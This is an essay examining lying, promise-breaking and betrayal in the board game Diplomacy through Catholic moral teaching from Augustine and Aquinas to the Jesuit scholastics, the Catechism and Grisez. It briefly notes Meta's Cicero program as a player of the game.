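# Promise-breaking and betrayal in the game of Diplomacy under Catholic teaching on fidelity

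## The game of Diplomacy and the Catholic terms for judging it

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set among the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. Allan Calhamer, an American, completed the design in 1954. The players negotiate before every round of moves, and the rules let them break any agreement. Players call it a "stab" when someone attacks an ally or drops an agreement without warning.

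Catholic theologians have argued about lies and promises for some sixteen centuries, mostly with oaths, debts, marriages and truces in mind. A board game is an unusual case for them. Does a player do wrong by breaking an alliance when everyone at the table knew it might happen, and does the answer change when the player is a program?

Meta built the program, Cicero, by combining a language model that writes messages with a planning engine that chooses moves. Between August and October 2022, it played 40 online games against 82 anonymous people, according to Meta's *AI Gameplay*. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

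### Why players need allies, and why they drop them

Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four provinces are supply centers, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each center it holds. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the first power to control 18 centers wins. The surviving players can also agree to end the game early and share a draw equally. Chance determines only which power each player gets at the start, and the rest of the game depends on the players' decisions.

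Players negotiate before every turn, for thirty minutes before the first and fifteen before each later one. They go off in twos and threes, often to another room, and may bargain, threaten, spread rumors, eavesdrop or sign documents. Each player then writes orders in secret, and everyone reveals them at the same time, so a player discovers an ally's betrayal too late to respond that turn.

Alliances matter because all units are equally strong, so one army cannot dislodge another by itself. It needs support, which means that a second unit gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. If a French army in Marseilles moves into Burgundy and the army in Paris supports it, the attack has a strength of two and dislodges an unsupported defender. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, so players negotiate for support. Most powers start with three units (Russia has four),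 too few to attack one neighbor while guarding against the rest. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, advised players to fight one great power at a time, with at least one ally, and to try to avoid fighting two alone.

The same arithmetic works against alliances later in the game. Twelve centers have no owner at the start, but the powers soon take them. A typical power then holds about five, and it can gain another only if some other player loses one. Winning takes 18 of the 34 centers. Two allies cannot both hold more than half, so a player who wants to win "must eventually stand alone", as the rulebook's overview puts it.

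Trust increases the temptation to betray an ally. A player who believes an ally's promise can move units from their shared border to the front, which helps both allies but leaves the trusting player defenseless on one side. Calhamer matter-of-factly advised players to exploit this by stabbing only when the blow would overwhelm the victim, and never for a single unit. If a player with five units captures one supply center from a neighbor with four, the balance becomes six against three. The rules don't require stabbing, though. A player who refuses to stab can still play for a draw, and gives up only some of the chances of winning alone.

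### The rule that agreements do not bind

The Wizards of the Coast rulebook introduces Diplomacy as a game of "negotiations, alliances, promises kept, and promises broken". Under its rules for the negotiating phase, players may say anything they wish, and their discussions and written agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". In one of the rulebook's worked examples, the Russian player deceives Germany by saying that his army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay, which blocks the German units whose moves depended on that space being empty.

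The rule has been stable. In *New Rulebook Edition*, a thread on the webDiplomacy forum, the player David Cohen listed five substantive changes between the 2008 and 2023 editions, none of which concerns negotiation. But the current publisher, Renegade Game Studios, has added some advice in its *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules*. These repeat that nothing a player says is binding, count lying as part of the game, and remind players that they are "role playing" as great powers. They also warn that what a player may say is not always what a player should say, mostly for the prudential reason that habitual liars run out of allies. The advice ends by going beyond prudence and asking players to keep the drama on the board and stay on good terms with the other people in the room.

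Calhamer left alliances unenforced because he wanted the game to be realistic and believed enforcement would ruin it. In his 1974 essay *The Invention of Diplomacy*, he recalled studying nineteenth-century European history at Harvard under Sidney Fay, whose book on the origins of the First World War described brief agreements between two or three powers, wholly or partly secret. He thought letting players lie and double-cross each other was the most realistic way to represent such dealings. Calhamer, who had begun studying law in 1953, predicted in *The Roots of Diplomacy*, the fuller text of the essay, that a duty to keep alliances would produce a "chivvying kind of negotiation" and then "the whole of contract law". He added that inventors of variants had tried enforcing alliances and found this out.

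Neither reason is moral. The second is an argument against having a referee for promises, but many everyday promises have no referee either. The wording of the rule also goes further than the argument needs, since "do not bind" could mean that the game attaches no penalty to a breach or that the players never committed themselves. Calhamer noticed that the freedom made some players almost euphoric, while one newcomer reported that it made others "shake like a leaf".

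Players have developed moral expectations that the rulebook never gave them. Calhamer described an "alliance" player who, in the extreme form, never breaks an alliance and tends to become furious when an ally does. A "balance-of-power" player usually keeps agreements but will break one to stop somebody from winning, or because an ally has foolishly left himself open to attack, and he shrugs off a stab with "That's Diplomacy". Each type says the other can't be trusted. Calhamer also knew players who agree with everyone before the first move, even when the agreements conflict, and decide which to honor as they write their orders. Such a player has not yet decided to break any particular promise, but he cannot intend to keep them all.

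### The Catholic authorities

The tradition's strict position on lying goes back to Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa. He wrote two short works on the subject and allowed no exceptions, not even to save a life. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar, adopted that conclusion and much of the reasoning. His *Summa theologiae* is divided into questions, and each question into articles. In an article, Aquinas lists objections to the view he means to defend, cites an authority against them, gives his own answer and then replies to the objections one at a time. In the question *Lying*, that authority is very often Augustine. Broken promises come up there only in passing. Aquinas replies in one paragraph to the objection that a person who fails to keep a promise has lied, and that since some promises ought not to be kept, some lies must be acceptable.

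The later scholastics, chiefly of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, were theologians who taught by commenting on Aquinas. They included the Dominican Cajetan and the Jesuits Molina and Lessius. They wrote at length about contracts, loans and war, and so had to ask what makes a promise binding and how serious it is to break one. Confessors' manuals then summarized their conclusions for priests, who needed to judge how serious a penitent's sins were. Merkelbach's *Summa theologiae moralis*, which had a Paris edition in 1949, is a late example of such a manual.

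Theologians wrote all of these, and a Catholic may dispute them on points the Church has not settled. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, cited here in the edition of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), has a different standing because it is the Church's official summary of its doctrine, approved by Pope John Paul II in 1992. Paragraph 2410, under the commandment against stealing, requires people to keep their promises and strictly observe their contracts "to the extent that the commitments made in them are morally just". Contracts fall under commutative justice, which governs exchanges between persons and requires strict respect for what each is owed. Someone who has taken another's goods unjustly must return them or make good the loss.

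The Catechism treats lying separately from promise-breaking, which it discusses with theft. Lying comes under the commandment against false witness, along with perjury. Paragraph 2482, in the USCCB's text, adopts Augustine's definition of a lie as "speaking a falsehood with the intention of deceiving", and paragraph 2485 condemns lying as wrong by its very nature, because the purpose of speech is to communicate known truth to others.

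The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* has changed its definition of lying. An older English version, still on the Vatican's website, defines it as misleading someone "who has the right to know the truth", but the 1997 revision dropped those words. Under the older wording, a Diplomacy player could have argued that a false answer about where a fleet is going is not a lie, because an opponent has no right to know. That argument now needs a different basis. Pleading that the lie was told in fun does not help much either. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* article that Catholic Answers hosts condemns even "jocose" lies, those told for amusement, partly because mutual confidence suffers when people commonly tell them.

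### Natural law, fidelity and the gravity of sin

Catholic theologians hold that the basic duties of honesty and justice apply to non-Catholics too, because they belong to the natural law, the moral law that human beings can know by reason, without revelation. According to the Holy See's text, this law is universal and unchanging, and its main precepts are those of the Ten Commandments. The passage quotes the Roman statesman Cicero for the point that nobody can abrogate it. It also concedes that the law's application can vary a great deal with circumstances and that people do not always perceive its precepts clearly. Applying it to a game with its own conventions therefore calls for some care. But if people can know these duties by reason, any player should be able to follow the arguments about promises, and may contest them.

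Fidelity is the virtue that concerns promises. Meagher's encyclopedia entry *Fidelity* compares it with truthfulness. A truthful person makes his words agree with what he thinks, and a faithful person makes his later actions agree with what he has promised. The Catechism uses a similar phrase, "constancy in keeping one's given word", in a paragraph on marriage (2365, Holy See text). A vow is a "deliberate and free promise" to God of something good and possible (USCCB text), and the Church can in some cases dispense a person from it. That dispensation does not cover promises between players, such as a promise to support the Austrian army into Serbia. The nearest equivalent between two people is release, in which the person who received the promise gives up the claim to have it kept.

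Catholic teaching judges the seriousness of a breach by distinguishing mortal from venial sin. Mortal sin, as the Holy See's text defines it, destroys charity, the love of God and neighbor, in the sinner, and leads to hell without repentance and forgiveness. A sin is mortal only if the matter is grave, the person knows fully that the act is sinful, and the person deliberately consents to it. Venial sin wounds charity without destroying it, and includes both less serious wrongs and grave ones committed without full knowledge or full consent. Observers may judge an act gravely wrong in itself, but they must leave judgment of the person to God. Because knowledge and consent belong to a mind, applying this scheme to a program requires further argument.

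A lie in itself is only a venial sin, but it becomes mortal when it does grave injury to justice or charity. According to the USCCB's text, its gravity depends on the truth it distorts, the circumstances, the liar's intentions and the harm to the victims. Meagher judges a broken promise by the type of commitment. A promise with the force of a contract binds in commutative justice, and breaking it in an important matter is a serious sin. A simple promise, made out of generosity without seeking anything in return, binds less urgently, and breaking one would not ordinarily be grave. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart. The promiser's intention usually settles the question, though the trouble and expense the other person takes on in reliance on the promise can also count.

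Agreements in Diplomacy are hard to place in this scheme. They are almost always exchanges. France keeps its fleet out of the English Channel because England will do the same, and each then moves its units elsewhere, relying on the other's word. In form, such an agreement is much closer to a contract than to a gift, and the teaching is strictest about contracts. But a betrayed player loses only a few pieces on a board and perhaps their good mood for the evening, which is hard to describe as grave matter.

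## Why a broken promise is not the same as a lie

By Aquinas's account, a player who stabs an ally may have behaved badly without having lied, though the victim is likely to call it a lie. A liar does wrong when speaking, while someone who breaks a promise does wrong later, by failing to keep it, and may have been honest when making it.

### What makes a statement a lie

In the 1947 English edition of *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas says that a lie usually combines three things: the statement is false, the speaker wills to say something false, and the speaker intends to deceive. He calls these material, formal and effective falsehood. All three are present if the English player makes up an imminent Italian attack on Marseilles and tells France about it so that France will send its armies south.

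A statement is a lie if the speaker wills to say something false, whether or not it is actually false. Aquinas classifies moral acts by what the will aims at, and the English player's will has no influence on whether Italy is really coming. He has not lied if he believes his warning and is mistaken, but he has lied if he thinks he is inventing the attack, even if Italy happens to be planning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

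Whether a lie requires an intention to deceive is more disputed. Aquinas holds that a statement the speaker thinks false is a lie even if he isn't trying to make anyone believe it, just as a heavy object is still heavy when someone holds it up. In his view, lies naturally tend to deceive, so the intention to deceive completes a lie but doesn't define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different definition as the most widely accepted among philosophers today, which requires the speaker to intend that someone believe the statement.

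Augustine, whose wording the Catechism borrows, was less certain than that wording suggests. In *De Mendacio* ("On Lying") he imagines a man who knows that robbers are waiting on a road and that a certain traveler never believes him. The man tells the traveler that the road is safe so that the traveler will avoid it. A second man, equally distrusted, truthfully warns a traveler about the robbers, hoping he will walk into them. Augustine considers four possible definitions of a lie. Depending on the definition, the first man lied, or the second, or both, or neither. Augustine is certain only that a willing falsehood told in order to deceive is a lie, and he leaves open whether anything else is. By Aquinas's definition, the first man plainly lied, despite his good purpose.

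The disagreement matters less for promises, because a player who makes a lying promise normally wants the other player to believe it. It matters more where listeners expect falsehoods, as they may in a game.

At a negotiating table, Aquinas's definition applies to more than speech, because "words" covers every kind of sign. In *Lying*, a newer translation of the question, the example is a man who signifies something false by nodding his head. A lie must also be voluntary. Aquinas says that animals reveal things to one another by instinct but don't intend to, so they are not making statements in the relevant sense.

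### The promiser who changes his mind

Aquinas discusses promises when he answers the objection that some lies must be acceptable. The objector argues that failing to keep a promise is lying and that some promises should not be kept. To support the second claim, the objector cites Isidore of Seville, a seventh-century bishop, who advised people to break their word when they had promised something bad.

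Aquinas agrees with Isidore that bad promises should be broken, so he has to deny that breaking a promise is lying. A man who means to do what he promises doesn't lie, because his words match his intention. If he then fails to do it, "he seems to act without faith in changing his mind". Aquinas excuses him if the promise was unlawful from the start or if circumstances have changed. Without either excuse, he is guilty of faithlessness rather than lying.

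Lying and faithlessness also differ in who is owed what. In the question *Of Truth*, Aquinas says that people owe one another the truth because they couldn't live together without believing one another. A promise adds an obligation to one person in particular. France can release England from a promise to stay out of the English Channel, but if England was lying when it promised, the release doesn't change that.

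In the article reproduced in New Advent's *Question 80. The potential parts of Justice*, Aquinas treats faithfulness to promises as part of truthfulness, which he says is broader. Yet in *Of Truth* he quotes Aristotle, who excludes the man who is "truthful in his agreements" from his account of truthfulness because agreements raise questions of justice. The two passages are somewhat in tension. Perhaps the best reading is that keeping one's word is always a kind of truthfulness, and is also a matter of strict justice when the other side is entitled to have the promise kept. Most Diplomacy alliances are exchanges, so they would then fall under justice.

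Saint Paul's broken travel plans, which Aquinas uses as his example, show how easily breaking a promise is confused with lying. Paul had promised the Corinthians that he would visit them on his way to Macedonia, and then wrote that he would go to Macedonia first. In his commentary on Paul's second letter to them, *Explanation of former promise*, Aquinas reports that they accused him of light-mindedness, because he had changed his mind, and of acting from worldly motives. Much of the defense that follows is that Paul did not lie. That is a good answer to a charge of lying, but the Corinthians could have accepted it and still thought him fickle. In the *Summa*, Aquinas adds that obstacles had arisen, though he still gives them as a reason why Paul "did not lie". By Aquinas's own definition, Paul's purpose at the time of writing was enough to clear him of lying, so he needed the obstacles only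 to clear himself of faithlessness.

### Four cases

A promiser either means to keep the promise or doesn't, and afterward either keeps it or doesn't.

| Intention when promising | What the promiser did | Lie? | Breach of fidelity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to keep it | Kept it | No | No |
| Meant to keep it | Did not keep it | No | Yes, unless there is an excuse |
| Did not mean to keep it | Did not keep it | Yes | Yes, unless there is an excuse |
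| Did not mean to keep it | Kept it | Yes | No |

The breach in the third row needs some defense, because Aquinas's reply deals only with the sincere promiser. His treatment of oaths suggests that an insincere promiser can break faith too. In the article *Whether an oath has a binding force?*, he holds someone who swears with a crafty private meaning to the oath as the other person soundly understood it. If the same goes for promises, a player can't escape the charge of breaking faith by arguing that he never meant to bind himself and so never really promised. It would be strange if he had to answer only for the lie and could use that lie as his defense for breaking the promise.

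The last row, a lie without a broken promise, is the least familiar. Suppose Austria promises Italy not to attack Venice while intending to attack it. Before the players write their orders, Austria learns that Russia is about to invade, so it keeps every unit at home. Austria has kept its promise, but it still lied, for the same reason that Sartre's prisoner did. Aquinas applies this reasoning to sworn statements in the question *Of Perjury*, where he judges that a man who swears to a truth he thinks false is more of a perjurer than one who swears to a falsehood he thinks true. Italy can't complain of a broken promise, though it might reasonably trust Austria less if it found out about the lie.

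The players Calhamer knew who agreed with everyone before the first move fit none of the rows. When such a player tells Turkey "I will support you", he seems to be lying about his own intentions, even though he hasn't decided to break the promise. Aquinas clears a promiser only "so long as he has a mind to do what he promises", and this player hasn't made up his mind. He implies that he has decided to support Turkey, and he knows he hasn't. He would still seem to have lied if he later happened to choose Turkey as his ally.

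### The Russian army in Prussia

In the rulebook's example, a Russian player says he will leave Prussia and then stays. Renegade Game Studios' 2023 edition uses the word "lied" for this, which makes the example a good test of the difference between a lie and a broken promise. Germany has ordered its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Because the Russian army holds, the German army can't leave Berlin and the fleet can't enter it.

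Whether the Russian player lied depends on when he decided to hold. If he had already decided when he spoke to Germany, he lied, and he would have lied even if Germany hadn't believed him. If he had also given his word as part of a bargain, he broke a promise when he wrote the order. If he meant to leave when he spoke and changed his mind only after the talks, he didn't lie, because he said nothing contrary to what he had in mind. He was still unfaithful if he had promised to leave and had no excuse for staying.

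The case is harder if he changes his mind before the talks end. Suppose he decides to hold with five minutes left, and Germany comes back to ask whether he is still leaving. If he says yes or nods, he lies, although what he said earlier was honest. If he changes the subject to Sweden, he doesn't lie, since Aquinas allows people to hide the truth prudently by keeping it back, but he will still break his promise when he writes the order.

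He might even have left the army in Prussia by accident. Under the rules, a unit without an order stays where it is, and a legal order written by mistake stands. A Russian player who forgot about Prussia was careless, but he neither lied nor went back on anything he had decided. Or he might have ordered the army to Livonia and been blocked by another unit of equal strength trying to enter. In that case he did try to move, and Aquinas says of oaths that when some mishap makes the thing impossible, the person seems to be excused, provided he does what he can.

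Once the players reveal their orders, Germany can distinguish the failed move to Livonia from the rest. But the order slip doesn't show whether a Russian player who wrote "hold" had planned it for half an hour or thirty seconds. Other evidence might help, such as what he had been telling Austria in the meantime. The rulebook can stipulate that its Russian was lying all along because he is invented, but a real German player who saw only the orders would be guessing.

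### Promises, predictions and reports of plans

"I will move out of Prussia" could also be a prediction, and someone who makes a prediction takes on no duty to bring it about. Aquinas gives the example of a man who swears that it will rain tomorrow. His oath can't oblige him to make it rain, because he has no power to do so. If the Russian player tells Germany that Turkey will attack in the fall and Turkey doesn't, he was wrong, but he lied only if he didn't believe it when he said it. Players can also predict their own conduct. A player who remarks that he and Germany will probably be at war by 1905 hasn't committed himself either to start a war or not to start one.

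A report of a present plan comes closer to a promise. "I'm planning to go to Livonia" is true if the plan exists at that moment and a lie if the speaker knows it doesn't. Aquinas says that a simple assertion about one's own future action is already true "in its cause", meaning the speaker's purpose. A player who has only reported a plan may drop it without being unfaithful, because he described his intention without committing to keep it. A promise also gives the other person something to rely on.

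"I have ordered the fleet to move" is different again, because it concerns something already done. If the English player has filled in his slip early and tells France this, knowing the order isn't on it, he has lied, and writing the order a minute later won't undo that. Aquinas similarly notes in *Of Perjury* that someone who has sworn to do a thing can still make good his oath, while someone who has sworn falsely about a fact cannot. If the order is on the slip when the English player says so, he hasn't lied, even if he then crosses it out before anyone sees it. Whether he has broken faith depends on whether he was also promising to leave the order in place.

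A player who tells an ally what he has ordered is often making a promise, since players seldom share their orders merely to inform. If France has just agreed to withdraw from the Channel and asks what England will do in return, "I've ordered the fleet to Norway" is England's side of a bargain, even though it is worded as a report. England might choose that wording so that France will hear a promise and England can later deny having made one. Aquinas's rule about crafty oaths, if it applies to ordinary speech, would hold England to what France reasonably understood.

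### Whether breaking a promise makes the earlier words false

Someone who wants to call every broken promise a lie has a better argument than the one Aquinas reports. The Russian player said, "I will move out of Prussia," and he didn't, so what he said was false. He also made it false on purpose, which seems worse than an ordinary mistake about the future.

Breaking a promise may make the earlier statement false, but it does not make that statement a lie. At most, the words were materially false, like an honest error. If later events could turn sincere words into a lie, two players who made the same promise with the same intention could differ in honesty only because another player's army blocked one of them at Livonia. A lying promise would also become honest if the liar later found it convenient to keep.

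Oaths are a harder case, because Aquinas seems to allow that a later action can make earlier words false. He writes that someone who swears to do a thing has to see that it gets done, "else his oath lacks truth", and in *Of Perjury* he counts failing to keep a binding oath as perjury, a wrong whose essence is falsehood. But he explains that the obligation depends on the kind of oath. When people swear about the past or present, the obligation falls on their act of swearing, which has to agree with the facts as they already are, whereas when they swear to do something, it falls on the thing itself, which they have to bring about. Someone who breaks this second kind of oath has failed to make his words true, but it doesn't follow that he spoke against his mind when he swore.

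Aquinas's explanation shows why a player who breaks a sincere promise isn't a liar, but not why he had to keep it. Aquinas says that someone who swears an oath must make his words true out of reverence for God, whom he has called as a witness. A plain assertion requires only that the speaker intend, when he speaks, to do what he says. A promise between two Diplomacy players has no divine witness, yet it is meant to do more than report an intention, so it fits neither case.

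### Augustine's remark that liars break faith

Aquinas separates lying from breaking faith, but Augustine seems to join them in *De doctrina christiana*, a work on interpreting Scripture. He writes that "no liar keeps faith in the matter about which he lies". He reasons that the liar wants to be trusted and betrays that trust by lying, and that everyone who breaks faith is unjust. If that is right, lying is already a kind of infidelity, and asking whether a player has lied or broken faith may seem pointless.

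Augustine says that everyone who lies breaks faith, but not that everyone who breaks faith has lied. A player who promises sincerely and later changes his mind breaks faith without lying. Augustine also means something different from the faith owed to a promise. In *De Mendacio* he says that a speaker owes it to "the faith of his utterance" to bring out what he has in mind. Anyone who makes a serious statement owes this, whether or not he promises anything. If England tells France that Italy is about to attack, knowing that it isn't, England has broken faith in this sense without having promised France anything.

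Aquinas knew the remark and used it as an objection to his view that some lies are only venial sins. The objection is that nobody would call a person faithless or wicked over a venial sin. He answers that even a venial sin can count as wickedness in a broad sense, because it departs from the equality that belongs to justice. He doesn't deny that liars break faith, and his answer doesn't require him to. If we distinguish the two senses of breaking faith, a lying promise can betray the same ally twice. If the Russian player never meant to leave Prussia, he abused Germany's trust that he was speaking his mind when he promised to leave, and he abused Germany's trust that he would do as he said when he wrote the order to hold. If he had moved out after all, he would have betrayed only the first trust.

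## What makes a promise bind and what ends its force

A player who promised sincerely and then stabbed his ally hasn't lied, so if he did wrong, it was by failing in a duty he still had after the conversation ended. Aquinas's remarks on lying don't explain where that duty comes from. His discussion of vows comes closer, because he takes a vow to be a promise made to God and so must first explain what a promise is.

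### From plan to promise

In New Advent's *Question 88. Vows*, Aquinas argues that a vow takes more than a firm purpose of the will. A person first deliberates, then forms a purpose, then promises, and only the promise completes the vow. Someone who stops at the purpose may fully mean to act, but he hasn't bound himself to anyone. Aquinas says that a person who merely intends to act has done nothing yet, while one who promises has already begun, like a man who has put his hand to the plough but hasn't started ploughing.

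Aquinas calls promising an act of reason, because reason directs things. By commanding or asking, a man directs what others will do for him, and by promising he directs what he will do for someone else. An Austrian player who privately decides to leave Venice alone has only a plan. It becomes a promise when he tells Italy and means Italy to count on it, because he has then in effect given himself an order for Italy's benefit. He has to say or signal it because people can't read one another's minds, though Aquinas allows silent promises to God. What he promises must also be something Italy would want. Aquinas says that telling a person you will do something against him is a threat, so "I'll take Venice if you move that army" isn't a promise, even if the speaker means it.

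Aquinas holds that the duty to keep a promise comes from natural law. He considers the objection that human law doesn't hold people to a simple promise, apparently because their wills are so changeable. He replies that honesty requires a person to keep any promise he makes to another, but that a civil obligation needs further conditions. The objection refers to Roman law, which generally gave no right to sue on a "naked pact", an agreement without the proper form. Wim Decock's *Jesuit freedom of contract* (2009) reports that Lessius later explained that the Romans did not oppose such agreements and only declined to enforce them in court, partly to avoid overloading the courts. The Diplomacy rule that agreements do not bind could likewise withhold enforcement and leave a moral duty untouched.

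Aquinas thinks a promise to another person gives him two benefits, the assurance that a service will come and then the service itself. In Diplomacy the assurance is often worth more. If Austria was never going to attack Venice this year, its restraint gives Italy nothing new, but knowing about it in advance lets Italy send the army in Venice to fight France. Catholic Answers' *Vows* (2019) also gives a social reason to keep promises, which is that someone who breaks his word disappoints a person who depended on it and so damages the mutual confidence that society needs.

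Aquinas also traces the obligation to the promiser's will and intention. A promiser can therefore set a date or a condition, and needn't act until the date arrives or the condition is met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this attention to the promiser's will was the main change Aquinas made to the theory he inherited. It left his successors with the problem that if the promiser's will creates the duty, he might also be able to decide how strict it is.

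### Fidelity or justice

If a promise binds only in fidelity, a player who breaks it has been unfaithful to his word, and his betrayed ally may fairly think less of him. If it binds in justice, the ally had a right to what the player promised, and the player has withheld something he owed, much like a debtor who doesn't pay.

According to Decock, moral theologians up to Cajetan (1469–1534) held that a promise binds as a matter of decency and that breaking it is a venial sin. Decock (2013), in *La morale à l'aide du droit commun*, quotes the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto (1494–1560) as placing promises under commutative justice, because a promiser does more than say something true; he pledges his faith to another person. This put the duty on stricter ground than Aquinas had, who classed the keeping of promises with truthfulness.

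Molina held that a promiser could choose to bind himself in justice or only morally, even in a serious matter. Lessius allowed no such choice. In his view, someone who promises also gives the other person a right to demand performance, which is why people say that a promise creates a debt. Someone who outwardly makes a serious promise must keep it in justice, on pain of mortal sin, once the other person has accepted it. Promises that merely show goodwill or loyalty bind less strictly, and breaking one is a venial sin.

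Pedro de Oñate, a younger Spanish Jesuit, found this far too strict and returned to Molina's view. He held that people take on contractual duties only if, when and as far as they want to. A promiser who isn't sure how strictly he meant to bind himself may assume the lighter duty. But Oñate still took promises seriously. He compared a promise to a gift in which the promiser, who can't hand over the thing yet, gives an obligation of equal value instead. Decock suspects that Oñate exaggerated his disagreement with Lessius.

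If Molina and Oñate are right, alliances pose a difficulty, because only England knows how strictly it meant to bind itself. Oñate's partial answer was to infer an unknown intention from what the promiser declared, then from regional custom, and only then from presumptions. A player who says "Deal, you have my word" at a table where people usually keep alliances would find it hard to argue afterward that he had meant something weaker. At a table where nobody expects an alliance to last beyond the year, the same words might commit him to less.

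The Jesuits also disagreed about whether the other person has to accept a promise before it binds. Molina thought acceptance wasn't needed, citing a few cases in Roman law in which a citizen's promise of money to his town bound him before the town had responded. Lessius replied that the law in those cases only stopped the citizen from taking the offer back. He compared the promiser's will to a flame, which can't heat a bowl of water until someone puts the bowl on the fire. Tomás Sánchez, another Jesuit, reasoned that a promiser is like a sovereign making a law for himself, and a sovereign can repeal his own law until someone else has acquired a right under it. Acceptance became the common requirement. Suppose Turkey offers to stay out of the Black Sea, and Russia asks for time to think and goes to talk to Austria. Turkey can still withdraw the offer on Lessius's view, but is already committed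 on Molina's.

Lessius held a person to a promise he had only pretended to make, because nobody could trust a contract if people could escape it by saying they had been pretending. Oñate held that a man who never inwardly agreed to bind himself has made no contract but owes damages for the wrong, while a man who agreed to bind himself but planned to default owes what he promised. In either case, a player who promises insincerely owes his ally something, which supports the view that a lying promise can lead to a breach of faith as well as being a lie.

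Twentieth-century manuals kept parts of both positions. Meagher's *Promise, Moral Obligation of a*, which lists three of them in its bibliography, distinguishes a contract from a simple promise partly by intention and acceptance. A promise binds in justice only if the promiser means to put himself under a serious obligation and the other person accepts it on that understanding. Most everyday promises meet neither condition. Players accept an alliance when they say "agreed" or shake hands, but they probably don't intend a grave obligation over a territory such as Belgium. Catholic Answers says of vows that nobody can bind himself under pain of grievous sin in an unimportant matter, even if he wants to. If the same limit applies to promises, an alliance might bind in justice, as an exchange, and breaking it might still be a light matter.

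### The other person's hope

Molina and Lessius both began with the promiser's will, though they disagreed about how much it can do. Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher who died in 2018, gave more weight to the person who receives the promise. In *What Are One's Responsibilities with Respect to Promises and Secrets?*, he defines a promise as a deliberate and free expression of both an intention to fulfill another person's hope and an acceptance of the added responsibility that comes from expressing that intention. Promises let people will something together over time. Without them, people couldn't cooperate dependably, and communities wouldn't work. Grisez concludes that since love requires Christians to build up community, it requires them to make and keep promises.

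Grisez, following the legal philosopher John Finnis, denies that a promiser creates the obligation out of nothing. Anyone who knowingly raises another person's hopes already has some responsibility, in fairness, not to disappoint them. A promiser raises or encourages the hope on purpose and explicitly accepts the duty, so more friendship or justice is at stake and his responsibility is greater. If the Russian player only reports a plan, telling Germany "I'm planning to go to Livonia" and knowing that Germany will rely on it, he has promised nothing, but he may still owe Germany a warning if he changes his mind.

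Grisez sets several conditions for a binding promise. The promiser must be capable of free and deliberate action, which excludes small children, and must understand roughly what he is taking on. A beginner who agrees to a veteran's five-year plan for the Balkans may not be bound to all of it. The other person must have a hope that the promise would fulfill, although the offer itself can arouse that hope and the person can consent tacitly. The promiser should be truthful and follow any relevant conventions, such as the legal forms for a contract. He also can't make a binding promise while implying that he has no responsibility to keep it, so players who agree to a rule that nothing said binds may be unable to make binding promises in the game.

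Grisez's account explains better than Oñate's why a breach hurts someone. England can't reduce France's hope by secretly intending a weaker commitment. But the account is less useful for determining exactly how much England owes, because it relies on judgments about fairness and the players' relationship. Two friends who have played together for years might owe each other rather different things than two strangers online who make the same agreement about the Channel.

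### Release and impossibility

Even if an alliance binds like any other exchange of promises, and players don't release one another in advance just by joining the game, the promise can lapse in several ways.

The simplest way for a promise to end is for the person who received it to release the one who made it. If Germany has promised to support a French attack on Belgium and France says not to bother, Germany is free. Grisez requires that the person giving up the claim be a competent judge of his own interests and make his meaning clear, so Germany can't treat France's silence as release. France can also accept a substitute, such as support into Burgundy. In a three-way alliance, each player can give up only his own claim. If England has promised both France and Germany to attack Russia, France's permission to stop doesn't free England from its promise to Germany. Meagher adds that a promise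 lapses if keeping it would be useless or harmful to the person who received it, so Germany needn't support a French army that no longer exists.

Impossibility also excuses a promiser, but Aquinas expects him to do whatever he still can. In New Advent's text, he gives the example of a man who vows to enter a monastery that then refuses to admit him. The man must try another if he chiefly wanted the religious life and picked this house because it suited him, but not if he meant to bind himself to this house in particular.

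Germany's promise about Belgium works the same way. Suppose Germany planned to support France into Belgium with its fleet in Holland, but England dislodges the fleet first. If the purpose of the promise was to get France into Belgium, and Germany also has an army in the Ruhr, it should use the army. If France had asked for the fleet specifically, perhaps because it didn't want a German army involved, the promise has probably lapsed. Germany is more at fault if the fleet is unavailable because Germany sent it to Denmark. Aquinas says that a person who makes his own vow impossible to keep must still do what he can and also repent of his fault.

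### Promises to do something wrong

A promise to do something morally wrong never binds. In *Whether an oath has a binding force?*, Aquinas says that a man who swears to commit a sin sins by swearing and sins again if he keeps the oath. Few orders in Diplomacy raise this problem, because invading a country on a board wrongs no one who lives there, but the negotiations do. For example, Russia might join Austria against Turkey if Austria promises to tell Turkey that it is still a friend. If lying is always wrong, and a lie told during a game is a real lie, Austria's promise does not bind.

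A player can also make conflicting promises to two allies. Catholic Answers says that no one can make a vow that would interfere with an obligation he already has, and the same should hold for promises between players. If Italy has promised Austria peace and then promises Russia to attack Austria, it can keep the second promise only by breaking the first, so only the promise to Austria binds. Russia still has a grievance, because Italy offered something it wasn't free to give and Russia may have moved its armies because of that offer.

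Some promises are acceptable when made but become wrong to keep. Aquinas gives the example of Herod, who swore to give a dancing girl whatever she asked for. She asked for the head of John the Baptist. Herod's oath could have been lawful if she had asked for something it was right to grant. Diplomacy players make smaller open-ended promises. If England tells France "I'll do whatever you need next spring" and France asks it to betray Germany, England's earlier promise to Germany limits what France can claim.

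### Threats and fraud

The rulebook allows players to threaten one another. Suppose Germany tells France to give up its claim to Belgium and stay out of Burgundy, or Germany and England will attack together. France agrees, then stabs Germany the next year and says it never had a real choice.

Aquinas finds two obligations in an oath made under compulsion, one to the person who forced it and one to God, whom the swearer called as a witness. The compulsion cancels the first, because someone who uses force deserves to have such a promise broken. The second remains, and the swearer should accept a material loss sooner than violate the oath, though he can afterward go to court to recover what he paid. Aquinas says that popes who absolved people from forced oaths were relaxing a real obligation for a just cause. The player of France swore no oath to God, so he has to consider only whether he is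 obligated to the player of Germany.

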